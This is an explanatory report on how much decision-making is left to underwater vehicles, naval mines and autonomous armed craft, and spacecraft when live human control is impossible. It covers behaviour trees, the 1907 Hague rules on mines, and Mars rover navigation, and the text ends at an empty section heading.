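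The second problem appeared a few days later, at the edge of the continental shelf. ALR-4 began to report that the distant seabed was dangerously close, and its minimum-height rule brought it back to the surface. Two more attempts to dive ended the same way. The operators could not diagnose the problem from the reduced data. After recovery, they found that the instrument could pick up false echoes in cloudy or plankton-rich water when the real seabed was out of range, and the trip had coincided with the spring bloom.

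The safety rule had worked, but it had also stopped the survey. Waiting on the surface was risky because waves could damage the fins and rudder. The operators sent the vehicle along the surface to shallower water, confirmed that it dived normally there, and replaced the planned route with one that followed an underwater ridge downwards, close enough to the seabed for the instrument to work. The vehicle got past 1,000 metres on this route.

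A more capable vehicle might have recognised the false echoes and carried on. NOC has instead proposed a setting that lets the operator tell the instrument to ignore echoes from the top of the water column, which would address the fault without giving the vehicle more freedom to decide. NOC has also filtered the recorded data to reduce the false readings.

Failures are also common when a ship is close by. Staff at Norway's Institute of Marine Research planned 18 missions for a 2022 cruise and attempted 11 launches. Three missions collected data and one completed its entire plan. One cruise is weak evidence about the average, but many missions never get far enough for onboard judgement to matter.

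### How the software chooses

The simplest vehicles follow a script from beginning to end. According to *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics* (2024), commercial vehicles such as Kongsberg's Hugin have made long-range deployments on scripted missions with limited intervention at the surface. The survey notes that people still plan and monitor these missions, and that current vehicles cannot reason about high-level goals.

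A script alone cannot handle a leak, so engineers place it inside a set of prioritised behaviours. NOC uses a behaviour tree, a branching list of conditions and actions that the software runs through repeatedly. Some branches run their steps in order and stop if one fails. Others, called fallbacks, try their options in order of priority until one works. In a simplified version of ALR-4's tree, the software would check for a serious fault, then look for a command from the operator, then continue the script. If a fault appears halfway along a survey line, the software reaches the emergency branch first on its next pass through the tree.

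A person put every option in the tree. The tree can combine them in an order that nobody foresaw, but the vehicle will still only surface, stop, abort or carry out a manoeuvre from its list. Engineers can read the tree and change it in a text file without rebuilding the program. On NOC's vehicles, this program is the top of three layers. The middle layer converts the top layer's choices into headings and speeds, and the bottom layer moves the rudder, fins and propeller.

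Rules of this type can also adapt the vehicle's work to its surroundings. In *SUAVE* (2023), a test case for researchers, a vehicle has to find and inspect a pipeline. In clear water it searches from higher up, where it can see more of the seabed, and in cloudy water it has to go lower. It must also cope with failing thrusters. The designers know both problems in advance, so the vehicle only has to detect which one it has met. The test case leaves out currents, sensor failures and battery life, which a real vehicle would also have to deal with.

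Onboard planners go further and choose the order of the work. Researchers commonly split the job in two. An upper planner picks tasks, each with a priority *p* and a duration *t*, to make the total priority as large as possible within the time *T* that the mission allows:

maximise Σ*p* subject to Σ*t* + travel time ≤ *T*

A lower planner then finds a path between the tasks that avoids obstacles and uses currents. If a current delays the vehicle, the upper planner can drop a low-priority task so that the vehicle still gets home. *A Novel Versatile Architecture for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle's Motion Planning* (2016) presents such a system but leaves sea trials to future work. *Autonomous Reactive Mission Scheduling and Task-Path Planning Architecture for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (2017) reports results from ten mission scenarios meant to resemble real ocean conditions. *Autonomy and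 Unmanned Vehicles Augmented Reactive Mission-Motion Planning Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (MahmoudZadeh and Powers, 2020) still describes underwater exploration as restricted to particular tasks with a low level of autonomy.

Operators have been slow to adopt adaptive planning software. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020) cites expert opinion that the most probable reason is uncertainty about how the vehicle will respond. If a vehicle following a script fails to appear, it has probably stopped somewhere along a known line, but the search area is larger if it has been choosing its own route.

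Some researchers now use a language model as the planner. In *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026), the model receives a fault report and writes a new list of waypoints, which a separate solver checks before the vehicle follows them. In a simulated run with jammed steering, the model identified a rudder fault, and the vehicle reached its recovery point without human help. The team also tested the system in a lake. These are early results, and the simulated vehicle went only about 1.4 metres down in the jammed-steering phase. In open water, a vehicle with a jammed rudder rarely needs a new route, because a slightly buoyant one such as ALR-4 can rise to the surface and wait for instructions. A new route would be more useful under ice, where the vehicle cannot surface.

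### Under the ice

The loss of NOC's Autosub2 in 2005 shows how a rule that is sensible in open water can be dangerous beneath an ice shelf. *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006), which takes its name from an Antarctic ice shelf, found that an abort command was as likely a cause as a loss of power. In open water, a vehicle that aborts its mission would normally float to the surface, where a ship could collect it, but under an ice shelf it would be trapped against the underside of ice hundreds of metres thick.

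The inquiry could not examine the vehicle, so it had to estimate where the fault originated. It put the chance of a manufacturing or assembly fault at 52 per cent, maintenance at 25 per cent and design at 14 per cent. It therefore mainly advised taking more care over connectors and wiring. Better onboard decisions might have helped if a false alarm triggered the abort, but not if the battery had died.

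In January 2009, NOC went back under the ice with Autosub3, at Pine Island Glacier. The dives were planned to let people make their last decision as late as possible. Each one began with five hours in open water, where the ship could monitor the vehicle and send an abort signal (Jenkins, Dutrieux and colleagues, 2012, *Autonomous underwater vehicle exploration of the ocean cavity*). Contact ended about five kilometres under the ice. The ship then left to do other work and came back to the meeting point at the programmed time.

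A risk analysis helped to set the length of the monitored stretch. Griffiths, in *Results of Expert Judgments*, combined experts' assessments of past faults with a version of the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive. In its standard form, the chance of surviving to a distance *r* is

*S*(*r*) = product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over every distance up to *r* at which a fatal fault occurred

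where *n* is the number of missions that got that far and *d* the number that failed there. If a vehicle has already travelled a monitored distance *x* safely, its chance of completing a mission of length *L* rises from *S*(*L*) to *S*(*L*)/*S*(*x*). Suppose that 90 per cent of missions survive the first 25 kilometres and 85 per cent survive 100. An operator who watches the first 25 kilometres and calls off the dive at any sign of trouble can commit the vehicle with a 94 per cent chance of success. Monitoring helps most when faults show up early.

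This caution used up a large share of the battery. *Exploration beneath Pine Island Glacier using AUTOSUB3* reports that the vehicle travelled 887 kilometres in 167 hours over six dives, of which 510 kilometres and 94 hours were under the ice. It therefore spent more than two-fifths of its time elsewhere. On one dive it hit the ice inside a crevasse, about 55 kilometres from open water, and had to get itself out without help. It came back with minor damage, and after repairs the team sent it under the ice twice more.

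In early 2018 NOC sent a long-range Autosub, nicknamed Boaty McBoatface, under the Filchner Ice Shelf. Sea Technology's *Boaty McBoatface AUV Completes its First Under-Ice Antarctic Mission* reports that it travelled 108 kilometres and spent 51 hours under the ice, and that the team was out of contact with it for 90 per cent of its time under water. In *Autosub Long Range AUV Deployments Beneath the Ronne and Filchner Ice Shelves*, McPhail, Templeton and colleagues describe how sea ice covered the recovery area at the end of a two-day dive. The team improvised by sailing the ship in figures of eight to break up the ice while the vehicle circled 800 metres below.

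Ran, the Gothenburg vehicle, had a similar record before its loss. Wåhlin said that "experience from over 40 missions below ice gave us confidence" (National Oceanography Centre, 2024). Ran's repeated success made it reasonable to send it again, but did not show that it would survive the next crevasse or electrical fault.

### The Navy's extra-large class

Navies want vehicles that can carry more and stay away longer than a research submersible. Phillips and colleagues describe the largest class, extra-large uncrewed vehicles, as mainly for national security and too expensive for ocean science. The US Navy's example is the Orca. Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, report that Boeing received a contract in February 2019 to build four Orcas. They also mention reports that China had deployed two HSU-001 autonomous submarines for surveillance.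 Neither article covers the Orca's present cost, schedule or equipment.

Larger vehicles tend to have more power and longer-range sensors, according to Phillips and colleagues, but size does not improve the acoustic link. A navy could use the added power and sensor range to navigate more accurately between fixes and detect hazards sooner. It could also use the larger battery to keep the vehicle submerged for longer, which would leave more decisions to the onboard software. The need for secrecy already discourages surfacing and has the same effect.

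### Which decisions the link forces on board

Experience with research vehicles allows their functions to be sorted by how long each decision can wait. The table applies to a vehicle beyond the reach of a cable or a fast short-range link.

| Function | Time available | Does the link force an onboard decision? | What people can still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and depth | A few seconds | Yes | Route, depth and speed |
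| Avoiding obstacles | Seconds, or a minute or two for a slow vehicle | Yes, in almost all cases | Minimum height, closed areas, which sensors to fit |
| First response to a fault | Seconds to minutes | Yes | Which response follows which alarm |
| Diagnosis and repair of a fault | Hours or days if the vehicle can surface | No in open water, sometimes under ice | Tests, reboot, new route, recovery |
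| Choosing what to survey | Usually until the next contact | No, unless the subject moves too fast | Area, priorities, when to stop |
| Classifying an object | Usually until the next contact | No, though the vehicle may have to choose which images to send | The identification itself |
| Releasing a payload | Depends on its purpose | No for a fixed place and time; yes if it must react to something that will soon be gone | Place, time, conditions, or a requirement to wait for approval |

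Whether a vehicle should consult its operator about an obstacle depends on its speed and on what the operator can see. At 0.7 metres per second, a vehicle that detects a rock 50 metres ahead has 71 seconds before it arrives, long enough for a 19-second exchange of text over the 5.5-kilometre modem link. But a line of text would give the operator little idea of which way to turn. The vehicle already has the sonar picture, so it makes sense for it to avoid the rock and report afterwards.

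Decisions about what to survey can usually wait until contact resumes because most of the seabed changes slowly, but features in moving water may shift or disappear before then. Phillips and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which a long-range Tethys-type vehicle, developed by the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute, followed boundaries between fresher and saltier water for five days. A route fixed in advance could not have captured the same measurements. People had chosen the feature, and the software decided only where to turn to stay with it. Without that software the scientists would have lost data, but the vehicle would have been just as safe.

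The low data rate is a smaller problem for classifying objects than it first appears, because the vehicle only has to recognise that an object looks out of place, and a person can decide later whether it is a rock, a wreck or a mine. A vehicle that photographs the seabed every ten seconds takes 360 pictures an hour, but a 1,000-bit-per-second modem can send only about nine of them, so something on board has to choose which to send. *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics* describes an anomaly detector that sends the operator only the unusual data. If the detector misses something, the complete set of images remains on board until recovery, provided the vehicle comes back.

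The payload a vehicle releases may be an instrument or a weapon. A vehicle that leaves an instrument at a chosen position follows an order given before the dive, and it can bring the instrument home if the position turns out to be unsuitable. A weapon may have to act within minutes or lose its target. Nasu and Letts describe the US Navy's CAPTOR mine, which launched a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. The submarine would have been gone long before a message could reach a commander and return, so the launch had to be automatic. The Navy could still decide whether and where to lay the mine.

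## Mines and torpedoes: weapons that act after control ends

The CAPTOR mine launched its torpedo without a human order, and other naval weapons had acted without orders for centuries. Nasu and Letts trace the practice back to fireships, which crews filled with gunpowder, set alight and left to drift into an enemy fleet. During the American Revolution, George Washington's side floated kegs of gunpowder toward British ships in the Delaware River but damaged none of them. According to The Indian Express' *How Iran's use of naval mines in Strait of Hormuz* (2026), each keg had a gunlock whose hammer would fall at a light knock.

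Navies first used mines on a large scale in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, when thousands lay around Russia's eastern ports. Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), a summary of a legal experts' workshop, records considerable losses to both fleets. Mines also damaged merchant shipping, and the damage continued after the war.

A torpedo usually runs for minutes, while a mine can stay active for months, but navies have fired a great many torpedoes. Nasu and Letts cite a count of about 14,750 fired by US submarines in the Second World War, which sank 1,314 ships, or about one for every eleven torpedoes. Some ships took several hits, but many torpedoes probably missed and endangered anything else in their path until they sank or stopped.

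### The rules of 1907

Governments discussed mines at the Hague Peace Conference of 1907. The leading naval powers wanted a ban, especially on unanchored mines. Newer naval powers refused because mines could slow a pursuing fleet and enforce a blockade. Britain proposed outlawing contact mines in the open sea. *Naval mines* (Letts, 2017) cites the explanation that Britain wanted to preserve its dominance.

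The result was Hague Convention VIII. Its preamble concedes that governments found it impossible to forbid automatic contact mines and would restrict them instead. A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it, and "automatic" means that the people who laid it do not directly control it, as War on the Rocks, an online publication on defence, explains. The full text, which the U.S. State Department publishes, sets these limits in Article I:

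| Weapon | Rule | Time it may stay live after its users have left |
|---|---|---|
| Unanchored automatic contact mine | Must become harmless within an hour of the end of control | One hour at most |
| Anchored automatic contact mine | Must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose | No fixed limit while the mooring holds |
| Torpedo | Must become harmless when it has missed its mark | Until it misses |

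*Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, which Docherty delivered for Human Rights Watch in Geneva, describes a ban that "covered all sea mines" unless they became harmless within an hour. The treaty text does not support this, because the one-hour rule applies only to unanchored contact mines.

The treaty requires these mines to become harmless "one hour at most after the person who laid them ceases to ...". Chatham House quotes this rule correctly but elsewhere describes the hour as starting when someone lays the mine. Nasu and Letts omit the hour and write that the mines must become harmless as soon as control ends. These differences matter to anyone who wants to use the rule as a model. Under the treaty's wording, a crew could control a mine all day before the hour began, and the mine could then remain dangerous for up to an hour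 with nobody controlling it.

Chatham House gives two reasons for the one-hour limit. The limit let a warship drop mines behind it and escape a pursuer, and it reduced the danger to other vessels afterwards. A ship travelling at 20 knots covers 37 kilometres in an hour. A loose mine on a current of half a metre per second drifts 1.8 kilometres in that time, but 43 kilometres in a day.

The one-hour rule governs how the mine is built. Nobody has to send a signal to disarm it, so the rule can work for a mine that nobody can reach, as long as the disarming mechanism works. The treaty lets the maker choose the mechanism.

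For anchored mines, the convention relies more on the conduct of governments. They must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time. If the mines "cease to be under surveillance", the government must announce the danger zone as soon as military needs allow. The drafters therefore expected some live mines to go unwatched. When the war ends, each power must do its utmost to remove the mines it laid.

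Other articles have gaps. Article II forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping, so a government can justify a minefield by naming a second purpose. Article VI required states whose mines did not yet meet the standard to convert them as soon as possible, but set no deadline. Under Article VII, the convention applies only if every country fighting in the war is a party to it, so a single non-party in the war frees the others from its rules.

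### Contact, influence and remotely armed mines

Contact mines remain in service. Sutton's *Guide To Iran's Naval Mines* (2026) describes the Maham-1, a moored mine with contact horns and, in most versions, a 120-kilogram warhead. It reacts the same way to a destroyer, a tanker or a fishing boat.

An influence mine fires without contact when its sensors register the noise, magnetic field, pressure change or other signature of a passing ship. Iran's Maham-2 lies on the seabed with a 320-kilogram warhead and can use acoustic or magnetic triggers. Sutton describes two settings that let it operate long after the crew that laid it has gone. An arming delay keeps it inactive for several days, and a ship counter makes it ignore a chosen number of vessels before it fires. Minesweepers often imitate a ship's signature to set off mines harmlessly. If the counter is set to ignore nine ships, a sweeper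 could make eight passes without setting off the mine and leave it in place for a later ship.

Some influence mines, like CAPTOR, are more selective. *From technology to law*, a legal article on sea drones, cites reports that Turkey's Malaman mine can identify and categorise ships and time its own detonation. The people who lay such a mine choose the place and the criteria, and the mine applies those criteria to ships that arrive later. Such a mine comes close to the US Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon, although the department's policy on those weapons excludes mines.

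According to Chatham House, operators can switch remotely armed mines off and on again after laying them, using coded acoustic signals. The low data rate of underwater sound matters little, because even a modem sending 100 bits per second can transmit a 100-bit code in one second. The mine must still be within range and have a working battery, and operators cannot confirm that it has switched off or on unless it can reply.

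In peacetime, the ability to switch a mine off also gives its owner a legal advantage. Most states agree that they generally may not lay armed mines in international waters in peacetime. The United States claims an exception for self-defence if the state laying the mines keeps a presence nearby to warn approaching ships. It also holds that a state may place controlled mines in international waters without notice, because inactive mines are no hazard to ships, provided they do not unreasonably interfere with other uses of the sea. Some states reject this position, and Chatham House describes the law as unsettled.

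### Why the convention fits modern mines poorly

On a literal reading, Article I does not cover a seabed influence mine, because the mine explodes without contact and has no mooring to break. Chatham House concludes that such mines instead fall under customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law. Customary law forbids mining that nobody can direct against a military target, but for influence mines it has no equivalent of the one-hour limit. War on the Rocks argues that the 1907 rules apply to influence mines too.

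Lawyers also disagree about how much of the convention has become customary international law. Chatham House treats the whole of it as binding on all states, at least for contact mines and torpedoes. Letts cites one authority who limits its customary force to contact mines, and another who does not settle the question.

The 1907 convention is still the only treaty devoted to naval mines, although governments have had chances to update it. Its parties promised to return to the subject within a few years, and a second convention was due in 1914, according to the Naval Submarine League, a US association. The First World War began that year. Sweden later proposed a protocol on naval mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty behind the Geneva talks, but found little support.

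Chatham House also reports an argument that the duty to disarm after breaking free does not apply to a mine capable of discrimination, because such a mine should attack only legitimate targets. Extending this exception to autonomous vehicles would be a large concession, because a sensor recognises physical signatures, while the lawfulness of an attack often depends on what a ship is doing. Nasu and Letts explain that a merchant vessel may become a target if it contributes effectively to military action or refuses an order to stop. Its engines may sound the same whether or not it has become a target.

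### Warship, torpedo or mine

Nasu and Letts found no international rule written for armed autonomous vessels. They examined three existing categories that could apply but recommended none, and concluded that how these vessels are classified will depend on what states come to accept.

#### Warship

A navy would gain most from having its vehicle accepted as a warship. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship belongs to a state's armed forces, bears the state's marks, and has a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. Read plainly, this excludes a vessel with nobody aboard. Nasu and Letts point out that the definition goes back to a 1907 agreement on converting merchant ships, when nobody had crewless vessels in mind, so the exclusion was not deliberate.

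The US Navy's legal handbook says that a warship's officer and crew need not be aboard. The 2025 Newport Manual, a restatement of the law of naval warfare, goes further and allows warships to be autonomous. *From technology to law* rejects both positions because it treats a physical crew as essential, and it adds that software cannot hold an officer's commission.

Warship status would give a vehicle the right of innocent passage, the right to travel continuously and peacefully through another country's territorial sea. Underwater vehicles must make that passage on the surface with their flag showing, where radio can reach them. In wartime, warships may also attack military targets, stop and search merchant ships, and enforce blockades. Nasu and Letts ask how a vessel with no crew could inspect a ship's cargo or judge whether it was resisting a search. They also warn that a coastal state might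 treat any vehicle able to attack by itself as a threat and seize or destroy it.

The 1907 convention does not require a warship to disarm when it loses touch with headquarters. That makes sense when a captain is aboard to make decisions. If states applied warship status to crewless vehicles without adding new conditions, a vehicle could keep a warship's right to attack with no person aboard or in contact with it.

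#### Torpedo

Nasu and Letts think the designer's intention would probably decide whether a vehicle counts as a torpedo. A vehicle built for a single attack would probably count as one, and a vehicle the navy expects to recover probably would not. A torpedo has no right of passage and must sink or otherwise become harmless when it misses.

That duty is straightforward for a weapon that runs in one direction for a few minutes, but a vehicle that can turn round and search again for a week has no obvious moment at which it has missed. Its operators could define that moment by setting a time limit before launch, but the convention does not require this.

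The Newport Manual classes the remotely controlled, explosive-laden boats that Russia and Ukraine have used in the Black Sea as weapons. Ukraine seems to treat its own boats the same way, since *From technology to law* found no public evidence that it had registered its Magura drones as ships.

#### Mine

If a vehicle counts as a mine, its users must take precautions for neutral shipping, notify other states of the danger zone, and remove or disarm the weapon afterwards. Modern mine law depends mainly on how a navy uses the device. The San Remo Manual, an earlier restatement of the law of naval warfare, defines a mine as an explosive device laid in the water, on the seabed or beneath it to damage ships or deter them from entering an area. Nasu and Letts doubt whether this definition covers a moving vehicle with explosives built in.

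Notification would be awkward for such a vehicle. A government can mark a fixed minefield on a chart, but a vehicle that patrols for weeks would need a danger zone as large as its patrol area. Mines, like torpedoes, have no right of passage. Placing one in another country's territorial sea without consent violates that country's sovereignty, and placing large numbers there could be an unlawful use of force.

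### A one-hour rule for armed vehicles

*From technology to law* proposes adapting the one-hour limit in the 1907 Hague convention on mines to crewless armed craft. A craft would have to neutralise itself within an hour of its operator losing control or oversight or, if it is fully autonomous, within an hour of losing contact with headquarters. One-way attack craft would have to neutralise themselves after missing, as torpedoes must. The article's main example is Ukraine's Magura drones, which operate on the surface, where an hour without radio contact suggests that something has gone wrong.

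Under water, an hour without contact is normal. The proposal would require an armed vehicle that surfaced every 12 to 24 hours, as the research vehicle ALR-4 did, to be disarmed for at least eleven hours of each dive. If the mechanism neutralised the weapon permanently, the weapon would become unusable during its first dive. Either version would come close to banning armed vehicles that stay submerged out of contact, although a vehicle could still carry a disarmed weapon and wait for permission to arm it, as remotely armed mines do.

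A rule that depended on the link alone would also let an opponent disarm every weapon in the area by jamming the signal for an hour. A time limit that starts at launch avoids this, because nobody can jam the vehicle's own clock from outside. The navy can also choose the limit in advance, though how long it should be is still open to debate.

### What the precedent supports

Docherty uses the 1907 convention to argue that weapons are unacceptably dangerous without human control. She also cites the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits antipersonnel landmines that victims set off but not those that an operator fires. Her last examples are the bans on chemical and biological weapons, whose effects can spread beyond anyone's control after release. She concludes that states should ban weapons that lack meaningful human control over the use of force.

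The convention allowed anchored mines to stay live for much of a war, and it allowed torpedoes that nobody could recall. Most states have since banned antipersonnel landmines by treaty, but they still regard naval mines as lawful weapons. A government could fairly cite this history to defend a weapon that it cannot contact.

But the same history includes limits on such weapons. An anchored mine stays where its crew put it and must become harmless if it breaks loose. A torpedo moves, but its run is short. A drifting mine can move for weeks, but the convention requires it to become harmless within an hour after control ends. An armed vehicle that roams for weeks out of contact is most like a drifting mine, because other ships cannot know where the danger is.

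Because an autonomous vehicle can steer, its operators can confine it to an agreed area, but only if the vehicle knows where it is. A vehicle with a compass fault like ALR-4's might leave its permitted area while its records showed it inside. A time limit would still work in that case, so an armed vehicle needs one as well as a boundary.

Navies have practical objections to the 1907 rules. The Naval Submarine League calls the rules largely unenforceable, and impractical if mining was to give any advantage. Levie's *Mine Warfare and International Law* (1972) argues that the mining campaigns of both World Wars showed how little the 1907 conference had achieved. Mines have damaged more US Navy ships since the Second World War than any other means of attack, according to a US Naval Institute report cited in Hindustan Times' *Iran's Sea Mines Are One of Its Most Powerful Weapons*. Navies often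 lay mines to keep an enemy out of an area, which a minefield that disarmed itself after an hour could not do.

This is a good objection to applying the one-hour rule to every weapon, which the convention never did, but a weaker one to limits on drifting weapons. The Naval Submarine League itself says that drifting mines caused both sides about equal trouble in wartime and were much harder to remove afterwards, so a navy that cannot find its own weapon also has reason to want it harmless.

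The difficulty of operating at sea does not by itself justify looser rules. In *Waging warfare at sea* (2026), Zeith, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that the organisation rejects some scholars' argument that the duties to distinguish civilians from military targets and to take precautions apply less strictly at sea. Several states have also rejected this argument in recent consultations.

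### Mines in the Strait of Hormuz

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026, has tested the rules in the Strait of Hormuz, one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. US officials said in March that Iran had laid mines there. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, estimated that there were ten, while President Trump doubted the reports. Even a small or uncertain number of mines helped keep ships away, although Iranian missiles and drones were a more immediate danger.

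*Mined and Blockaded*, a legal analysis published by Just Security in April, argues that Iran broke its duties to take precautions, announce the danger of its mines and make them harmless. It relies on reports that Iranian crews in small boats laid mines in the dark without recording their positions, and that some later drifted. If so, Iran could neither warn ships accurately nor remove the mines. The factual claims come largely from US officials, whose country was at war with Iran.

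Unlike an ordinary defensive minefield, Iran's mines were meant to push merchant ships into lanes near its shore, where it could control traffic and collect tolls, according to the US Navy's top officer (Schuler, 2026, *Iran Mining Hormuz to Funnel Ships Into Its Waters, U.S. Navy Says*). *US cleared Hormuz mines* (Stephen, 2026) reports that US forces had cleared the main international lanes by September, but that Iran's rocket-launched mines could bring the danger back. In November, *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip* (Stickings and Watkins, 2026) reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards were claiming daily that ships had hit mines, and that naval experts did not believe them.

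The rules on warning and removal depend on the people who laid the mines keeping records and being willing to cooperate. A disarming mechanism inside the mine needs neither, but a government has to install it first, and there is no sign that Iran's mines have a short time limit. Without one, a ship has to find and neutralise each mine, which Chatham House says typically takes several hours. The National Maritime Foundation's *Evolving Legalities of Post-Conflict Mine Clearance* points out that neutral countries that depend on the route often share the cost. An armed vehicle that had lost contact would be harder to clear than a mine if it were still moving.

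## Spacecraft too far away for live control

A spacecraft at Mars or Uranus, unlike a submersible under ice, usually has a working link to Earth. The main obstacle to live control is signal delay, which engineers can calculate years in advance. They can therefore decide early which choices to make on Earth and which to leave to the spacecraft.

### Delay at each planet

The one-way delay is the distance divided by the speed of light, 299,792 kilometres per second. Over one astronomical unit (AU), the average distance between Earth and the Sun, it is 499 seconds. Uranus orbits the Sun at an average of 19.2 AU, which gives

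19.2 × 499 = 9,581 seconds,

or about 2 hours 40 minutes each way. The delay varies because Earth and the other planet are sometimes on the same side of the Sun and sometimes on opposite sides.

| Destination | Distance from Earth | One way | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 s | 2.6 s |
| Mars | 55–401 million km | 3–22 min | 6–45 min |
| Uranus | 2.6–3.2 billion km | 2.4–2.9 h | 4.8–5.8 h |
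| Neptune | 4.3–4.7 billion km | 4.0–4.3 h | 8.0–8.7 h |

JPL's *Ice Giants Pre-Decadal Survey Mission Study Report* (2017), a set of designs for missions to Uranus and Neptune, puts the longest one-way signal time to Uranus at 2.9 hours. Signal travel time is only the minimum wait, since the team also needs time to think and a free antenna. In one of the Uranus designs, operators would receive only a 15-minute beacon signal in three weeks out of four for much of the eleven-year cruise, because little happens on the way that needs a quick response.

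### Arriving before the news does

When Perseverance landed on Mars on 18 February 2021, signals took just over eleven minutes to reach Earth and the descent took about seven, so the rover was on the ground before anyone at JPL could know that the descent had begun. Onboard software compared camera images with a map to work out the rover's position and steer it towards safe ground. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026) notes that people had marked the safe ground on that map beforehand. The paper, which came out of a workshop of engineers and scientists from JPL, universities and companies, also makes a strong case for moving decisions on board.

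At Uranus the delay would be much longer. In the first design in the JPL study, an orbiter releases a probe that drops into the planet's atmosphere, collects the probe's data, and then fires its engines for about an hour to slow down enough for Uranus to capture it. The timeline below uses the longest delay and assumes that the orbiter forwards the probe's first signal at once.

| Hours after probe entry | At Uranus | On Earth |
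|---|---|---|
| 0 | Probe enters the atmosphere and starts sending data | Nothing |
| Up to 1 | Probe's signal ends | Nothing |
| 2 | Orbiter turns to point its engines | Nothing |
| 2.9 | | First signal from the probe arrives |
| 3 | Engine burn starts | |
| 4 | Engine burn ends | |
| 5.8 | Earliest possible reply to the probe's first signal | |
| 5.9 | | News that the burn has started |
| 6.9 | | News that the burn has ended |

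The probe would finish its work almost two hours before the signal that it had started reached Earth. By the time a reply could reach the orbiter, the burn would have ended 1.8 hours earlier, and the orbiter would be either in a 180-day orbit or on its way past the planet. Elsewhere the study allows only two hours between probe entry and the burn, and on that schedule the first signal would reach Earth about six minutes before the burn ended.

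The operators would still make most of the decisions. They would release the probe 60 days before arrival and then move the orbiter off the probe's path. The probe has no engine to steer with, so its release fixes where it will enter. *Scientific rationale for Uranus and Neptune in situ explorations* (2017) recommends photographing the probe against the stars soon after release, to predict more precisely where it will arrive. Sixty days leave time for nearly 250 exchanges at the longest delay. During the arrival, the spacecraft has to carry out the timed sequence, keep its antenna and engines pointed correctly, and cope with any fault.

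Once in orbit, the spacecraft would follow plans from the ground for about four years. It would send data home in a daily eight-hour session at 15,000 bits per second. At that rate, a single-colour picture from its main camera would take about 43 minutes to send, even after compression. Operators would send it corrected positions for the planet and moons so that its cameras pointed correctly. Its orbits would eventually last about 50 days, a pace at which the signal delay matters little.

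### How operators divide the work

Operators could not control the earliest spacecraft after launch. Pioneer 4, which the United States sent past the Moon in 1959, had no radio receiver, and a hydraulic timer triggered the mechanism that slowed its spin. Ono and colleagues call such craft fully autonomous in execution but unable to adapt. Later spacecraft carried computers and receivers that let people send new sequences of commands, which made the spacecraft more dependent on the ground.

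JPL's engineers plan Perseverance's drives and choose how much control to give its software. *VLM-Empowered Multi-Mode System for Efficient and Safe Planetary Navigation* (2025) describes five driving modes, ranging from letting the software choose the whole path to driving a set course with no hazard checks. On the rover's 178th Martian day, or sol, operators directed the first 15 metres of an 85-metre drive and let the software do the rest, along a ridge and up a slope.

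#### Safe mode

Almost every spacecraft has a safe mode. If a reading such as battery power goes outside its limits, the software stops the planned work, keeps the spacecraft powered and waits for instructions. Safe mode needs very little judgement on board because people on Earth diagnose the fault. It suits a spacecraft that is coasting or a rover that can stand still. Entering safe mode during the burn at Uranus would end the mission, so engineers have to decide before arrival how the software should keep the engines going after a fault.

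#### Onboard navigation

A spacecraft approaching a small body may not see it well enough to aim until it is very close. In September 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately struck Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across. Dimorphos was 11 million kilometres from Earth at the time, so sending a picture to Earth and getting a reply would have taken about 75 seconds, during which DART would have travelled more than 450 kilometres. People had chosen the target years earlier, but because of this delay, software on board found it in the camera images and steered towards it.

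Deep Impact, which sent a projectile into a comet, and OSIRIS-REx, which collected a sample from the asteroid Bennu, also navigated by camera. OSIRIS-REx was originally going to touch down using laser ranging, but Bennu proved far rockier than expected. The team on Earth judged that method too risky and switched to an experimental one based on images, which the software then used to guide the touchdown.

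#### Avoiding hazards

NASA's Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, used a program called AutoNav. According to *Neural Radiance Maps for Extraterrestrial Navigation and Path Planning* (2026), the software took a pair of images, mapped how difficult each patch of nearby ground would be to cross, chose an arc, drove along it, then repeated the process. Perseverance's version, ENav, does these steps at the same time, so the rover can plan its route while driving.

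ENav looks up to 15 metres ahead and ranks a list of possible paths, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*. A separate check called ACE then tests the best ones. According to *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (2021), ACE estimates the highest and lowest positions each wheel could take on the terrain and rejects a path if the worst case is unsafe. *MLNav* (2022) measured an average of 12 milliseconds per check on a processor similar to the rover's, so the 377 checks of the ordinary method would take 4.5 seconds. If none of the best paths passes, the software has to work through the whole list. Researchers have trained models to pick promising paths sooner, while ACE still decides whether a path is safe.

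The commissioning tests ended on sol 122 with a 30-metre drive in which operators deliberately put the goal behind a rock, and ENav steered the rover round it. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the rover has since used ENav for about 90 per cent of 32.1 kilometres, and that the software raised the average daily distance about tenfold. Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously* gives a record of 411.7 metres in one Martian day. Curiosity, which landed in 2012, had made about 6.2 per cent of its journey autonomously, according to Robotics Center's *Perseverance smashes autonomous driving record on Mars* (2026). The two rovers crossed different ground, so software may not explain the whole gap. The 90 per cent figure measures distance, and people chose the destinations for nearly all of those drives.

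#### Choosing what to measure

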